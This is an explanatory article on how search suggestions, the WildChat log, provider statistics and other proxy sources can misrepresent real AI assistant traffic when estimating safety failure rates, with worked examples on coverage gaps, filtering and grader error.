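# How well search suggestions, public chat logs, provider statistics and simulated users represent real AI assistant use

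## What stands in for real assistant traffic, and how it can mislead

Assistant traffic is all the conversations and requests that an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini receives over a period. Ideally, researchers would use this traffic to measure how often an assistant gives dangerous advice or how many of its users are in distress. Hardly anyone outside the company that runs the assistant can see it, so researchers use other data in its place, called proxy sources.

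Privacy is the main obstacle to studying real assistant traffic. Much social media activity is public, but people talk to chatbots one to one, and the company keeps the record. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, accept that the most informative evidence about leading models is often available only to the labs that built them. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold chat logs. The logs might show customers using a product for unsavoury purposes, and a competitor could use the model's answers to copy it cheaply. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a paper for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation, Nicholas (2024) called the result a "use case information gap".

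Outsiders can still red-team a system, which means attacking it on purpose to find its faults. This shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does. In 2024, researchers found chatbots giving voters wrong polling places and registration rules, and Google soon stopped Gemini from answering any questions about elections. Nicholas points out that nobody could judge whether this protected voters or cut them off from useful information without knowing how many people asked Gemini such questions and how they asked them.

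Five kinds of proxy source do most of the work:

- Search suggestions are the completions that a search engine offers while someone types. Researchers collect them and turn them into test questions, on the theory that people ask assistants much the same things.
- Public chat logs are real conversations that users agreed to release or put online themselves. One of them, WildChat, holds a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which its makers collected by offering free access to ChatGPT models in return for consent to publish.
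- Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The prompts double as a record of what people ask.
- Provider statistics are totals that a company computes from its own logs. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), for example, breaks ChatGPT messages down by topic, country and age group and releases no conversations.
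- Simulated users are language models that write the user's side of a conversation, often from a description of an invented person. Researchers can make as many as they like, in any situation they can describe.

Whether any of these is representative depends on the target population, meaning the users and conversations someone wants to draw conclusions about. For example, a log might represent English-speaking hobbyists of 2023 quite well without representing this year's teenagers at all.

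A coverage gap is a part of the target population that has no chance of appearing in the source. An English-only collection has a large gap, since over half of ChatGPT's active adult users write mainly in another language, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). That analysis has a gap of its own because it omits everyone under 18. Selection bias arises when some users or conversations are more likely than others to enter the source. Nicholas expects it in donated chat histories, because people with the interest and technical skill to donate may differ from everyone else. Collecting more data in the same way does not correct coverage gaps or selection bias.

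Even providers may analyse only part of their traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations from ChatGPT's production traffic, meaning the provider's own records of the released product in use. They left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, business accounts, requests from other companies' software, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history. Someone with an embarrassing or frightening question might well prefer a Temporary Chat. Williams and colleagues state that their rates describe the filtered traffic.

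### Messages, conversations, users and tokens

Prevalence is the share of messages, conversations or users in which a behaviour occurs, and it can vary widely depending on which unit is counted. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that healthcare accounts for more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide. It also reports that one in four of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million regular users sends a healthcare prompt in a given week, and that more than 40 million people do so on a given day.

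All three can be true of the same traffic, because people who ask about their health also ask about many other things. Someone who sends twenty messages in a week, one of them about a rash, counts as a health user, but only one in twenty of their messages is about health. The period counted also matters. The daily count of 40 million is about 5% of 800 million, and counting over a week instead raises the share of users roughly fivefold.

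No fixed ratio converts a share of users into a share of messages. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages, a ratio of seven. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%, a ratio of five. The suicide figures can't be compared this way because the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs.

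Conversations are a third unit for counting, and they can give the highest failure rate. If a model writes nineteen good replies in a conversation and mishandles the twentieth, only 5% of its replies failed, but the whole conversation counts as a failure.

Counts of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes, measure computing work better than they measure how people use assistants. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of different models. They also found that programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. At three times the length, a quarter of all requests would make up half of all tokens. By contrast, programming, maths and data analysis together made up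 4.6% of consumer ChatGPT messages in September 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports from OpenAI's files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Counting tokens rather than messages explains only part of the difference, because the two services also have different customers.

### How the mix of conversations sets the failure rate

Suppose someone sorts all of an assistant's conversations into groups that do not overlap. The overall failure rate is then a weighted average:

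overall failure rate = sum over all groups of (share of traffic × failure rate within the group)

A small group can dominate this sum if the model does badly enough in it. Suppose crisis conversations, such as those in which the user is thinking of suicide, make up 0.2% of an assistant's traffic, and the model fails in 10% of them and 0.01% of everything else. Crisis conversations contribute 0.2% × 10% = 0.02% to the overall failure rate, and the rest contribute 99.8% × 0.01%, or about 0.01%. The overall rate is about 0.03%, and about two thirds of the failures happen to people in crisis.

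Now give the same model to an evaluator whose source contains fewer such conversations, or none.

| Where the conversations come from | Crisis share | Failures from crisis conversations | Failures from all others | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 0.2% | 0.020% | 0.010% | 0.030% |
| Source with few crisis conversations | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.010% | 0.012% |
| Source with no crisis conversations | 0% | none | 0.010% | 0.010% |

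The source with no crisis conversations gives no information about how the model does in them, though the model fails a thousand times as often there. Its estimate of the overall failure rate is only three times too low, which may look decent for rare events.

These sources mislead evaluators more when they compare models. For example, a successor might fail half as often in ordinary conversations (0.005%) but twice as often in crises (20%). Its overall failure rate on real traffic would be about 0.045%, compared with 0.03% for the old model. Yet the successor would look safer on both substitute sources. It would score 0.009% against the old model's 0.012% on the source with few crisis conversations, and 0.005% against 0.010% on the source with none.

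### Three sources of error

The error in the table is a wrong mix of conversations. Any source that depends on people's willingness to share can have this problem, which is why Sheahan and Carroll expected WildChat to under-represent sensitive uses. An evaluator who knows the true share of each group of conversations can reweight the source to match, provided it contains enough conversations from each group.

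A source can also have every group in the right proportion and still mislead, because conversations under the same label differ. In the invented example, suppose crisis conversations make up the correct 0.2% of the source but are short, one-question exchanges in which the model fails 2% of the time instead of 10%. The estimate drops to about 0.014%, less than half the true rate. Such a mismatch in length is realistic. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had two user messages or fewer, and OpenAI treats long conversations about self-harm as particularly challenging for its models.

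Test sets that developers fill with hard cases are biased in the opposite direction. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 model at 91% compliance with its desired behaviour. It would be a mistake to put the remaining 9% into the formula as the failure rate for all such conversations, because OpenAI chose examples that were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

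Even a test that uses real user messages can mislead if its set-up differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues gave recorded ChatGPT conversations to newer models and compared the results with what happened after release. The largest errors came mainly from such differences, and less from changes in what users were asking.

Mislabelling by the grader can also distort the measured rate. A grader is a language model that labels conversations or responses by written criteria, and at this scale it does nearly all the reading. When the behaviour being measured is rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one good response in a thousand,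 the invented assistant with a true failure rate of 0.03% will have a measured rate of about 0.127%. That is about four times the true rate, and nearly four flags in five will be false. On the source with no crisis conversations, the same grader will give a rate of about 0.109%, so the two measured rates will be close even though the true rates differ by a factor of three.

No grader can determine some labels from the text alone. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks for an email demanding an overdue payment, which could be for a phishing scam or an awkward exchange with an acquaintance.

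Matching failure rates in a proxy source and production traffic do not rule out grader error. If the same grader labels both, a kind of failure that it always misses will be missing from both counts.

### When a test finds no failures

Evaluators often run a large test and find no failures. If the test covered n independent conversations, the rule of three gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the true failure rate. With a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that chance to 5% gives a p very close to 3/n when p is small. For 100,000 conversations, the bound is 0.003%.

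The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic to show that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 WildChat conversations. That rate is low, but for a service that handles a billion conversations a week it would mean 30,000 failures weekly.

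The bound applies only to the population the sample came from, and it is much looser for small groups within that population. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the rule to subgroups such as age bands, and each subgroup then needs its own n. Suppose a test of 100,000 conversations finds no failures. If 200 of them are crisis conversations, the upper bound for crises is 3/200, or 1.5%. If only 20 are, the sample is too small for the shortcut, and the exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 14%. A model that fails in one crisis conversation out of ten would show no failures in those 20 about 12% of the time. If the sample contains no crisis conversations, it gives no bound for them, however large it is.

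A finding of zero failures also depends on how reliably the grader detects them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for people who review medical trials, lists two questions to ask when a study reports no events: how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n, or 0.006% for 100,000 conversations. Repeated conversations from the same few users weaken the bound further because they are not independent.

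No realistic sample is big enough to reliably catch the rarest and worst failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a test of one million would probably miss. Such a test has about a one in ten chance of catching it, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations.

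## Search suggestions as test questions

Search suggestions are the easiest proxy source to collect, since a short program can gather thousands of them. Most are questions that people really ask, but they ask a search engine rather than an AI assistant, and the search company has already removed some of the questions.

### How a search engine makes its suggestions

As someone types, Google's autocomplete looks for common real searches that match the words so far. According to Google's help page *How Google autocomplete predictions work*, it also considers the query's language, the location it comes from, trending topics and the user's past searches. It can predict single words and phrases too, using word patterns from across the web as well as searches. A suggestion may therefore be a query that nobody has ever typed in full.

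Search suggestions vary with place and time. In a 2020 blog post, Google showed that "driving test" brings up different endings in California and Ontario, with "centre" spelled differently. After a basketball team wins a big game, autocomplete may suggest searches about that game, even if searches for the team are more common overall. Google therefore warns against treating autocomplete as a list of the most common queries. The suggestions also come without counts, so a researcher can learn that people ask whether blood in phlegm is serious, but not whether that is one health search in a thousand or one in a million.

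Many of Google's results pages also have a box headed "People also ask", which lists questions related to the search. Opening a question shows a short answer and usually adds more questions to the list. Google's explanations of autocomplete do not cover how Google picks these questions, but its content policies for Search set common rules for its "predictive and refinement features".

Researchers collect search suggestions by writing a list of seeds, which may be single words, such as the names of diseases, or the openings of questions. A program enters each seed and saves the suggestions, and the researchers then remove duplicates and anything off topic. Small differences in a seed's wording can change which suggestions appear. In *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) gave Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, a formal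 and a conversational version of the same question opening. Each version returned nearly 1,200 suggestions, but only 579 appeared in both lists.

With modest effort, researchers can collect common phrasings from search suggestions in any language the engine serves. They can also publish the list without exposing anyone's private conversation.

Suggestions also record mistaken beliefs. GooAQ (2021) contains millions of questions collected through Google's autocomplete. (QA)² (2023) focuses on search queries that contain doubtful assumptions. A question such as "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" has no correct date, because she didn't discover it. A correct response must point out the error. Few people writing test questions from scratch would think to include many like this.

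### What Google removes

Google filters its predictions in two steps. Automated systems try to block any that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, or that lead to such content. Staff then remove rule-breaking predictions that get through, along with close variations. The rules exclude dangerous, harassing, hateful, sexually explicit and terrorist content, violence and gore, and vulgar language. Autocomplete also has four rules of its own, against predictions that someone could read as:

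- taking a side for or against a politician or party, or making a claim about taking part in an election or about its integrity
- making a health claim that could be medically hazardous
- linking a named person with disparaging or sensitive terms, or exposing private information about them
- accusing a person or group of a serious malevolent act without well-established evidence

The systems may also leave out a prediction if it seems likely to lead to little reliable material, as with rumours after a major news event.

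Google blocks search predictions it considers dangerous, including those about self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse. This makes sense for suggestions that appear while someone is typing something else, but these are the topics a safety evaluator most needs to ask about. People still type such questions into search and put them to assistants, yet the questions have little or no chance of entering a test set harvested from suggestions. If the target population is everyone who asks an assistant about their health, the test set has a coverage gap where a bad answer can do the most harm, much as in the earlier example whose source had no crisis conversations.

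The gap is easy to overlook because the filter may remove some questions on a topic and leave others. The rule on dangerous content covers suggestions that directly facilitate harm, and Google allows exceptions for educational and scientific context. A question about the warning signs of an eating disorder could therefore pass where a question about hiding one would not. The harvested set would then appear to cover eating disorders but contain only the questions that a worried parent or a student might ask. The health rule could similarly remove questions whose false assumptions might hurt someone and leave those whose false assumptions are harmless.

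### Measuring the filter with stereotypes

Google publishes its rules for removing predictions, but not how many predictions they remove. Some of the best outside evidence comes from research on stereotypes, in which researchers enter the same question opening for different social groups and record when the search engine returns no suggestions.

Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, used openings such as "Why are Asian parents so" to collect about 2,000 stereotypes about 274 groups from the search suggestions of Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. They reasoned that people give politically correct answers when asked directly about stereotypes, but search more honestly at home. None of the three engines suggested a stereotype about LGBTQ+ people, though people probably do search for them.

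Leidinger and Rogers (2023), in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, compared moderation on the same three engines. They found that the engines heavily moderated completions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples, but moderated those about age and gender much less. In a talk, *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?* (2023), they showed completions that got through, describing women as "controlling" and men as "shallow". Yahoo let through the most. DuckDuckGo tended to show nothing for sensitive groups, while Google sometimes offered favourable completions instead. A set of test questions collected from Google can therefore miss some topics and be too favourable in tone.

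In November 2023, Liu and colleagues checked the suggestions for 146 groups on Google and Baidu as an anonymous user. Google returned no suggestions for any of the seven groups defined by sexual orientation, or for 21 of the 30 peoples. Baidu returned none for two of the seven sexual-orientation groups, but it also had none for boomers, hipsters and blondes, probably because Chinese users are not very familiar with those labels. Outsiders can't tell whether the company removed a missing question or hardly anyone asked it.

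Even when suggestions appeared, they often did not match the opening. On Google, 53% either dropped the opening or switched to a different group. For example, an opening about schoolgirls could lead to a question about why teenagers are so depressed. Counting suggestions per opening without reading them would therefore overestimate how well the set covered each group.

In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024), Leidinger and Rogers applied the method to language models instead of search engines. They wrote question openings such as "Why are" and "What should" for 171 groups and had seven openly available models complete them. Of the 4,176 responses from each model, an automatic classifier flagged 162 from Falcon as toxic and no more than 12 from any other model.

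The largest number of toxic responses concerned peoples and ethnicities. Search engines heavily moderate suggestions about these groups, so a test set of Google suggestions would have contained little about them. Leidinger and Rogers avoided this problem by choosing the groups themselves, but as a result their prompts are not evidence of what people ask. The method can show that a model produces stereotypes about a group, but not how often its users will see them.

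The results also depended on whether the prompts included the special formatting that normally marks a user's message to a chat model as part of a conversation. When Leidinger and Rogers left it out, so that the models continued the text as a search box would, toxic responses rose from 0 to 155 for Starling and from 1 to 136 for Llama-2. Finished chat products include the formatting, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for their users.

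### HealthSearchQA

Google researchers made HealthSearchQA to test Med-PaLM, an early medical language model. The dataset has 3,173 questions in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) and 3,375 in their 2022 preprint. The researchers entered medical conditions and their symptoms into a search engine, which they do not name, and collected the commonly searched questions that it displayed to everyone who entered the same term. A typical question is "How serious is atrial fibrillation?"

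For the main human evaluation, they drew 100 of these questions at random and added 40 from two older sets of consumer health questions. One panel of clinicians wrote reference answers. A second panel of nine then rated those answers and answers from Med-PaLM and the general model it was built on, Flan-PaLM, without knowing the source of each. The raters judged that 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers could lead to harm, compared with 5.9% of Med-PaLM's and 5.7% of the clinicians'. Five people without medical training also rated the answers, and judged 80.3% of Med-PaLM's and 91.1% of the clinicians' to be helpful.

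These results are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced both systems, but the limits that Singhal and colleagues stated still apply to anyone who reuses the questions. All the questions are in English, and most have neutral wording that reveals nothing about who is asking. Only one clinician rated each answer. Singhal and colleagues also acknowledged that getting information out of patients is a key challenge in clinical work, and a test with ready-made questions leaves this out.

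The list of seeds determines the mix of topics, so a rare disease can contribute as many questions as a common one. Scoring every question equally therefore gives a failure rate for the list, not the rate the public would encounter. The sample was also small. If the raters had found no harmful answers among the 140, the true rate could still have been about 2% by the rule of three, even for questions of this kind.

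Singhal and colleagues describe the questions as reflecting real consumer queries. That is a fair description for people who type common health searches in English, but the questions may not represent people who talk to an assistant about their health.

### A suggested query and a real request

To take an invented example, a search engine might suggest "can you take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets". A sound answer would be that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of these medicines, so it is best to ask a pharmacist first.

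Suppose a woman pastes her father's discharge letter into an AI assistant. The letter lists ramipril and a diuretic, and includes a warning about his kidneys. She writes that he is 79, that she has been giving him ibuprofen for his knee all week, and that she feels awful because his ankles have started to swell. Two messages later, she mentions that he has hardly passed any water since morning.

The message still includes the suggested query, but the same answer would now be dangerous. This combination of drugs can injure the kidneys, and he needs urgent medical care. The assistant could fail her by skimming past the letter, never asking how he is, or reassuring her because she plainly wants reassurance. A test that uses only the suggested query can't catch any of these failures.

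Real prompts also tend to be much longer than searches. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the prompts in their comparison had more than 20 terms, compared with two to four for a typical human search. The search figure comes from older research, not from the same users. The conversations averaged about five exchanges each, whereas a suggested query is a single line.

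Their data allow a closer comparison, because assistants often turn a user's prompt into web searches. Almost all of these searches had fewer than 10 to 15 terms. To write them, the assistants shortened the user's request and sometimes added terms from earlier in the conversation. A test set of search queries contains only this kind of shortened text.

Much of the difference in length comes from what people want. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of conversations with AI models that can search the web, found an average prompt length of 57.1, compared with 594.9 in the public chat log WildChat. It attributes the gap to different aims, since people using a model with web search are more likely to ask for current facts. A few long pasted documents can raise an average, so the gap between typical prompts may be smaller than tenfold. Even so, search suggestions probably represent quick factual questions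 better than requests to edit a letter or talk through a problem.

Individual messages in health conversations can be short, however. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) filtered two public chat logs down to about 11,000 conversations in which people sought health information. The average user message was 24 tokens long, or under 20 words. But 45% of the conversations had more than one user message, and 18% had four or more. People often left out details at first and supplied them later. They frequently described their own problem in mental health conversations, but mainly asked for information in most other specialties.

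Paruchuri and colleagues call single-question sets such as HealthSearchQA a poor proxy for these exchanges. Their own collection is also incomplete, because they removed non-English conversations and those that the logs' makers had labelled toxic.

### What newer health evaluations use instead

Newer health tests try to add some of what a bare query lacks. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses conversations with several turns. Paruchuri and colleagues object that existing datasets of this kind are synthetic, which limits what researchers can learn from them about how real patients talk. This matters because, in trials with real people seeking medical help, chatbots sometimes failed to draw out the details they needed.

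*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later Google study, combined 2,257 questions from web searches, templates of chatbot conversations and patients' calls to their healthcare teams. The researchers matched each question with an anonymised medical record that could plausibly fit it. Gemini 3.0 Flash then answered the questions with no record, with a short summary of the patient's conditions and medicines, or with the full clinical notes.

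One question was about the clinical significance of tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. Without a record, the model explained the term and its possible causes. The matching record was for a woman with a persistently fast heartbeat, weight loss and chronic fatigue. Given that record, the model could point out that her symptoms might be connected. The general explanation would serve many people well, but this woman needed an answer that considered her symptoms together.

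Clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions, and they knew what was in the records even when the model had not been given them. On a scale from −1 to 1, average helpfulness rose from 0.13 without a record to 0.53 with the short summary and 0.49 with the full notes. Ratings for safety and accuracy did not change significantly, partly because many were already high.

With more context, the model also had more details to miss. One person who asked about the common signs of syphilis had a possible exposure from a previous year in their record, and the model missed it even when given the full notes. The same question would have counted as easy if it had come from search suggestions, with no record attached.

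## WildChat, conversations collected in exchange for free access

Unlike search suggestions, WildChat contains whole conversations between people and a chatbot, including follow-up questions and the model's replies. Researchers have used it extensively to study users, train models and build tests. But its users had to find a little-known web page and agree to have their conversations published, which affects who they were and what they asked.

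### How the collection worked

In April 2023, researchers from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, and three universities put two free chatbots on Spaces, the part of the machine-learning site Hugging Face where people host demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the conversations collected.

Visitors first saw an agreement about the collection, use and sharing of data. A pop-up then asked for a second confirmation: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." Only people who accepted both could chat. They paid nothing and needed no account. The researchers covered the cost and suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for budget reasons.

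The server recorded each request with the visitor's IP address and technical details such as the browser version. Each request included the conversation so far, so the researchers could join requests into whole conversations by matching the earlier text, IP address and browser details. They then ran software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar information. Finally, they replaced each IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same address, and kept the country and state.

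People who analyse WildChat usually treat each hashed IP address as one user. The resulting user counts are approximate, because someone who chats at home and then in a library counts as two users, while a whole office on one network may count as one.

The chatbots were also simpler than ChatGPT. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports, based on the service's public source code, that the model received the messages and a few settings, but had no access to web browsing, uploaded files or other tools. It also did not remember earlier conversations. The Allen Institute for AI notes that GPT-4 might call itself GPT-3 in WildChat, while the same model on ChatGPT's website named its version correctly, possibly because of hidden instructions there.

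### The two releases

WildChat has grown since 2024, and papers that cite it may be using quite different data.

| | 1M release | 4.8M release |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to April 2024 | April 2023 to July 2025 |
| Conversations, full version | 1,039,785 | 4,743,336 |
| Conversations, open version | 837,989 | 3,199,860 |
| Hashed IP addresses, full version | 204,736 | 2,641,054 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.5 | 1.7 |
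| Languages | 68 | over 70 |

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the full count for the larger release, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for the open versions. The larger release includes most of the smaller one and also covers later models. Suh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini account for 90% of the conversations in the larger release.

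IP addresses placed 21.6% of users in the first release in the United States, 15.6% in Russia, 10.0% in China and 4.6% in Hong Kong. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in the last three, so a free service without registration had an obvious appeal there. English made up 53% of exchanges, followed by Chinese at 13% and Russian at 12%. In the open version of the larger release, about 1.4 million of the 3.2 million opening messages are in English, according to *EUDAIMONIA* (2026). This variety of languages is an advantage over English-only test sets.

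### What the toxicity filter removes

Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers over the first release: OpenAI's moderation tool and Detoxify, an openly available model. At least one flagged 10.5% of user messages and 6.6% of the chatbot's replies as toxic. The tools often gave different results, with both flagging only 3.7% of user messages, but manual checks suggested that most flags raised by only one tool were correct.

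OpenAI's tool alone flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log collected through the Chatbot Arena website. Nearly 89% of the toxic user messages in WildChat were sexual. The tool's rate for self-harm was only 0.05%.

The open versions leave out every conversation in which either tool flagged any message from the user or the model. In the larger release, that removed 1.54 million conversations, about a third of the total. The open dataset is still called WildChat-4.8M, although it holds 3.2 million. Researchers need permission to use the full version.

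This makes the open version safer to share but much less useful for safety research. Anyone measuring how often users ask for explicit, hateful or violent material will count only what the classifiers missed. OpenAI's tool also has a self-harm category, so the filter can remove conversations where users talk openly about suicide. The conversations about suicide that remain are probably more indirect. Google's search suggestions have a similar gap, where a topic may seem to be covered even though its most dangerous questions are missing.

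Long conversations are also more likely to be removed, because one flagged message removes the whole conversation. If the tools flagged 2% of messages at random, a two-message conversation would have a 4% chance of removal and a twenty-message conversation a 33% chance. Real flags cluster by topic and user, but the filter still removes long conversations more often, and a model has more chances to go wrong in those.

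Filtering also removes some of the model's own failures. If a user asks an innocent question and the model replies with abuse, the classifiers should flag the reply, and the whole conversation is removed. The remaining replies therefore make the original models look better behaved than they were. Running the remaining prompts through a newer model does not solve this, because the prompts that led to the worst replies are missing too.

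### WildChat and Bing Copilot

In 2024, the Washington Post reported that researchers considered WildChat's conversations "largely representative" of how people use chatbots, as quoted in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?* Its reporters, Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman, started with nearly 200,000 English conversations and kept the first prompt each user sent each day, which left nearly 40,000 prompts. The programmer Simon Willison, in *What do people really ask chatbots?*, gives the results for a random sample of 458 queries: 21% creative writing and role-play, 18% homework, 17% search and other inquiries, 15% work or business, and 7% coding.

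*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) still describes WildChat as covering the full range of how people use AI.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), working at Microsoft Research, compared WildChat with private logs from the English-language interface of Bing Copilot, the assistant attached to Microsoft's search engine. The logs covered January to September 2024. The researchers excluded anyone who appeared before April, so that most remaining users would be new.

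Hicke and Tomlinson sampled Copilot users by how many days they were active, because most people used it on only a few days and a simple random sample would have contained few regular users. They drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more who were active on 50 or more days, for a total of 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. They classed users as low-activity (1–10 active days), middle-activity (11–25) or high-activity (26 or more). To follow the user base as a whole, they also sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day.

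The study used the open 4.8M release of WildChat and treated each hashed IP address as a user. It excluded addresses that looked like shared networks, including any with more than 161 conversations. The main analysis ends at the end of August 2024 because automated requests inflate the later months' data. GPT-4o-mini labelled the purpose and subject of each conversation in both datasets.

People used the two services for very different mixes of purposes. Information lookup means asking a simple factual question. Information gathering is closer to research, such as comparing products. Website navigation means typing something like "facebook" to get to the site.

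| Purpose | Copilot, first ten days | Copilot, last ten days | WildChat, first ten days | WildChat, last ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information lookup | 62.4% | 49.2% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Information gathering | 12.7% | 19.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| Text generation | 6.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
| Website navigation | 5.3% | 1.7% | almost none | almost none |

The WildChat period began in spring 2023, about a year before the Copilot period, so its final ten days give the fairest comparison. During those days, users asked the model to write or edit something in more than half of WildChat conversations, compared with about one in nine on Copilot.

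Such a difference can change a safety estimate. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of lookups and 0.2% of writing requests. With the shares from the last ten days, these two purposes would contribute about 0.52 percentage points to the overall failure rate on Copilot and 0.28 on WildChat. A tester who relied on WildChat would underestimate their contribution on Copilot by nearly half.

The subjects differed too, even among people who used either service on ten days or fewer. In this group, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot conversations, while programming made up 14.5% on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot. Copilot users asked more about travel, shopping, their homes and cars, and health.

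WildChat's users were most like Copilot's high-activity group, but were not a close match even for them. Hicke and Tomlinson measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and is zero when they are identical. The divergence between WildChat and Copilot in users' purposes was 0.34 for low-activity Copilot users and 0.26 for high-activity ones. The divergence in subjects was 0.28 for low-activity users and 0.19 for high-activity ones.

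Experience with an assistant does not seem to turn occasional users into highly active ones. On Copilot, people who became frequent users already behaved differently in their earliest conversations, and individuals changed little afterwards. The overall mix of use shifted mainly because newcomers had different habits. A log of early adopters is therefore unlikely to show how later users behave, even if it covers the same people for years.

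The comparison has several limits. The Copilot data come from 2024, and assistants and their users have changed since then. The Copilot sample used an English interface, while WildChat is multilingual. Identifying WildChat users by IP address may blur the differences between its activity groups, though it does not affect the overall mix of purposes. People open a search engine's assistant to look things up, so Copilot's place beside Bing explains some of the gap, which would probably be smaller for ChatGPT.

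A comparison with OpenAI's own figures also suggests that WildChat overrepresents work and requests to produce something. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian IP addresses and compared them with OpenAI's global data on ChatGPT. Users asked the model to produce something in 74.8% of the Australian conversations, compared with 39.8% in OpenAI's data. Work accounted for 61.1%, compared with 37.3%. Differences in country, period and unit of counting could explain part of these gaps, but probably not all.

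The Post's account is fair as a list of things people do with chatbots, and keeping only one prompt per user per day stopped long sessions from dominating its figures. But the claim that WildChat is "largely representative" doesn't specify a population, and the Copilot comparison is good evidence against using WildChat's proportions for ordinary users of a mainstream assistant. WildChat looks more professional than Copilot, while Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) calls it more casual and creative than Claude traffic. WildChat can still be useful for some purposes despite the poor match in topics, since Williams and colleagues found it loosely predictive of failure rates in ChatGPT.

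### Requests written by software

The number of conversations in WildChat has huge spikes from September 2024 onward. Many conversations in these spikes begin with the same instructions followed by different text, as if a program were sending them. Developers were probably using the free chatbots instead of OpenAI's paid API.

Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters. They found 774 templates, and conversations using them made up 39% of the open 4.8M release. The most common template appears about 200,000 times and is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Others are requests to tidy lists of ingredients, translate recipes or decide whether a text is a job advertisement.

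The number of apparent users spikes at the same times. Karnam and colleagues found that about 95% of the hashed addresses in the full release have only one conversation. Many may belong to real people who tried the chatbot once, but a program that keeps changing its address would produce the same pattern. Limiting each address to one conversation, a common way to reduce the influence of heavy users, would not remove that program's requests.

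Cleaning removes much of the data. After excluding duplicates and everything already in the first release, Suh and colleagues had about 1.02 million English conversations from the larger release. They then dropped conversations whose first message contained a seven-word sequence that appeared more than 100 times, which left about 248,000. The same filter left 301,000 from the first release, so the larger release added fewer conversations than the first had supplied.

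The first release also includes automated use. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports removing 5,777 apparently scripted accounts from it, about 6% of the English-language users considered.

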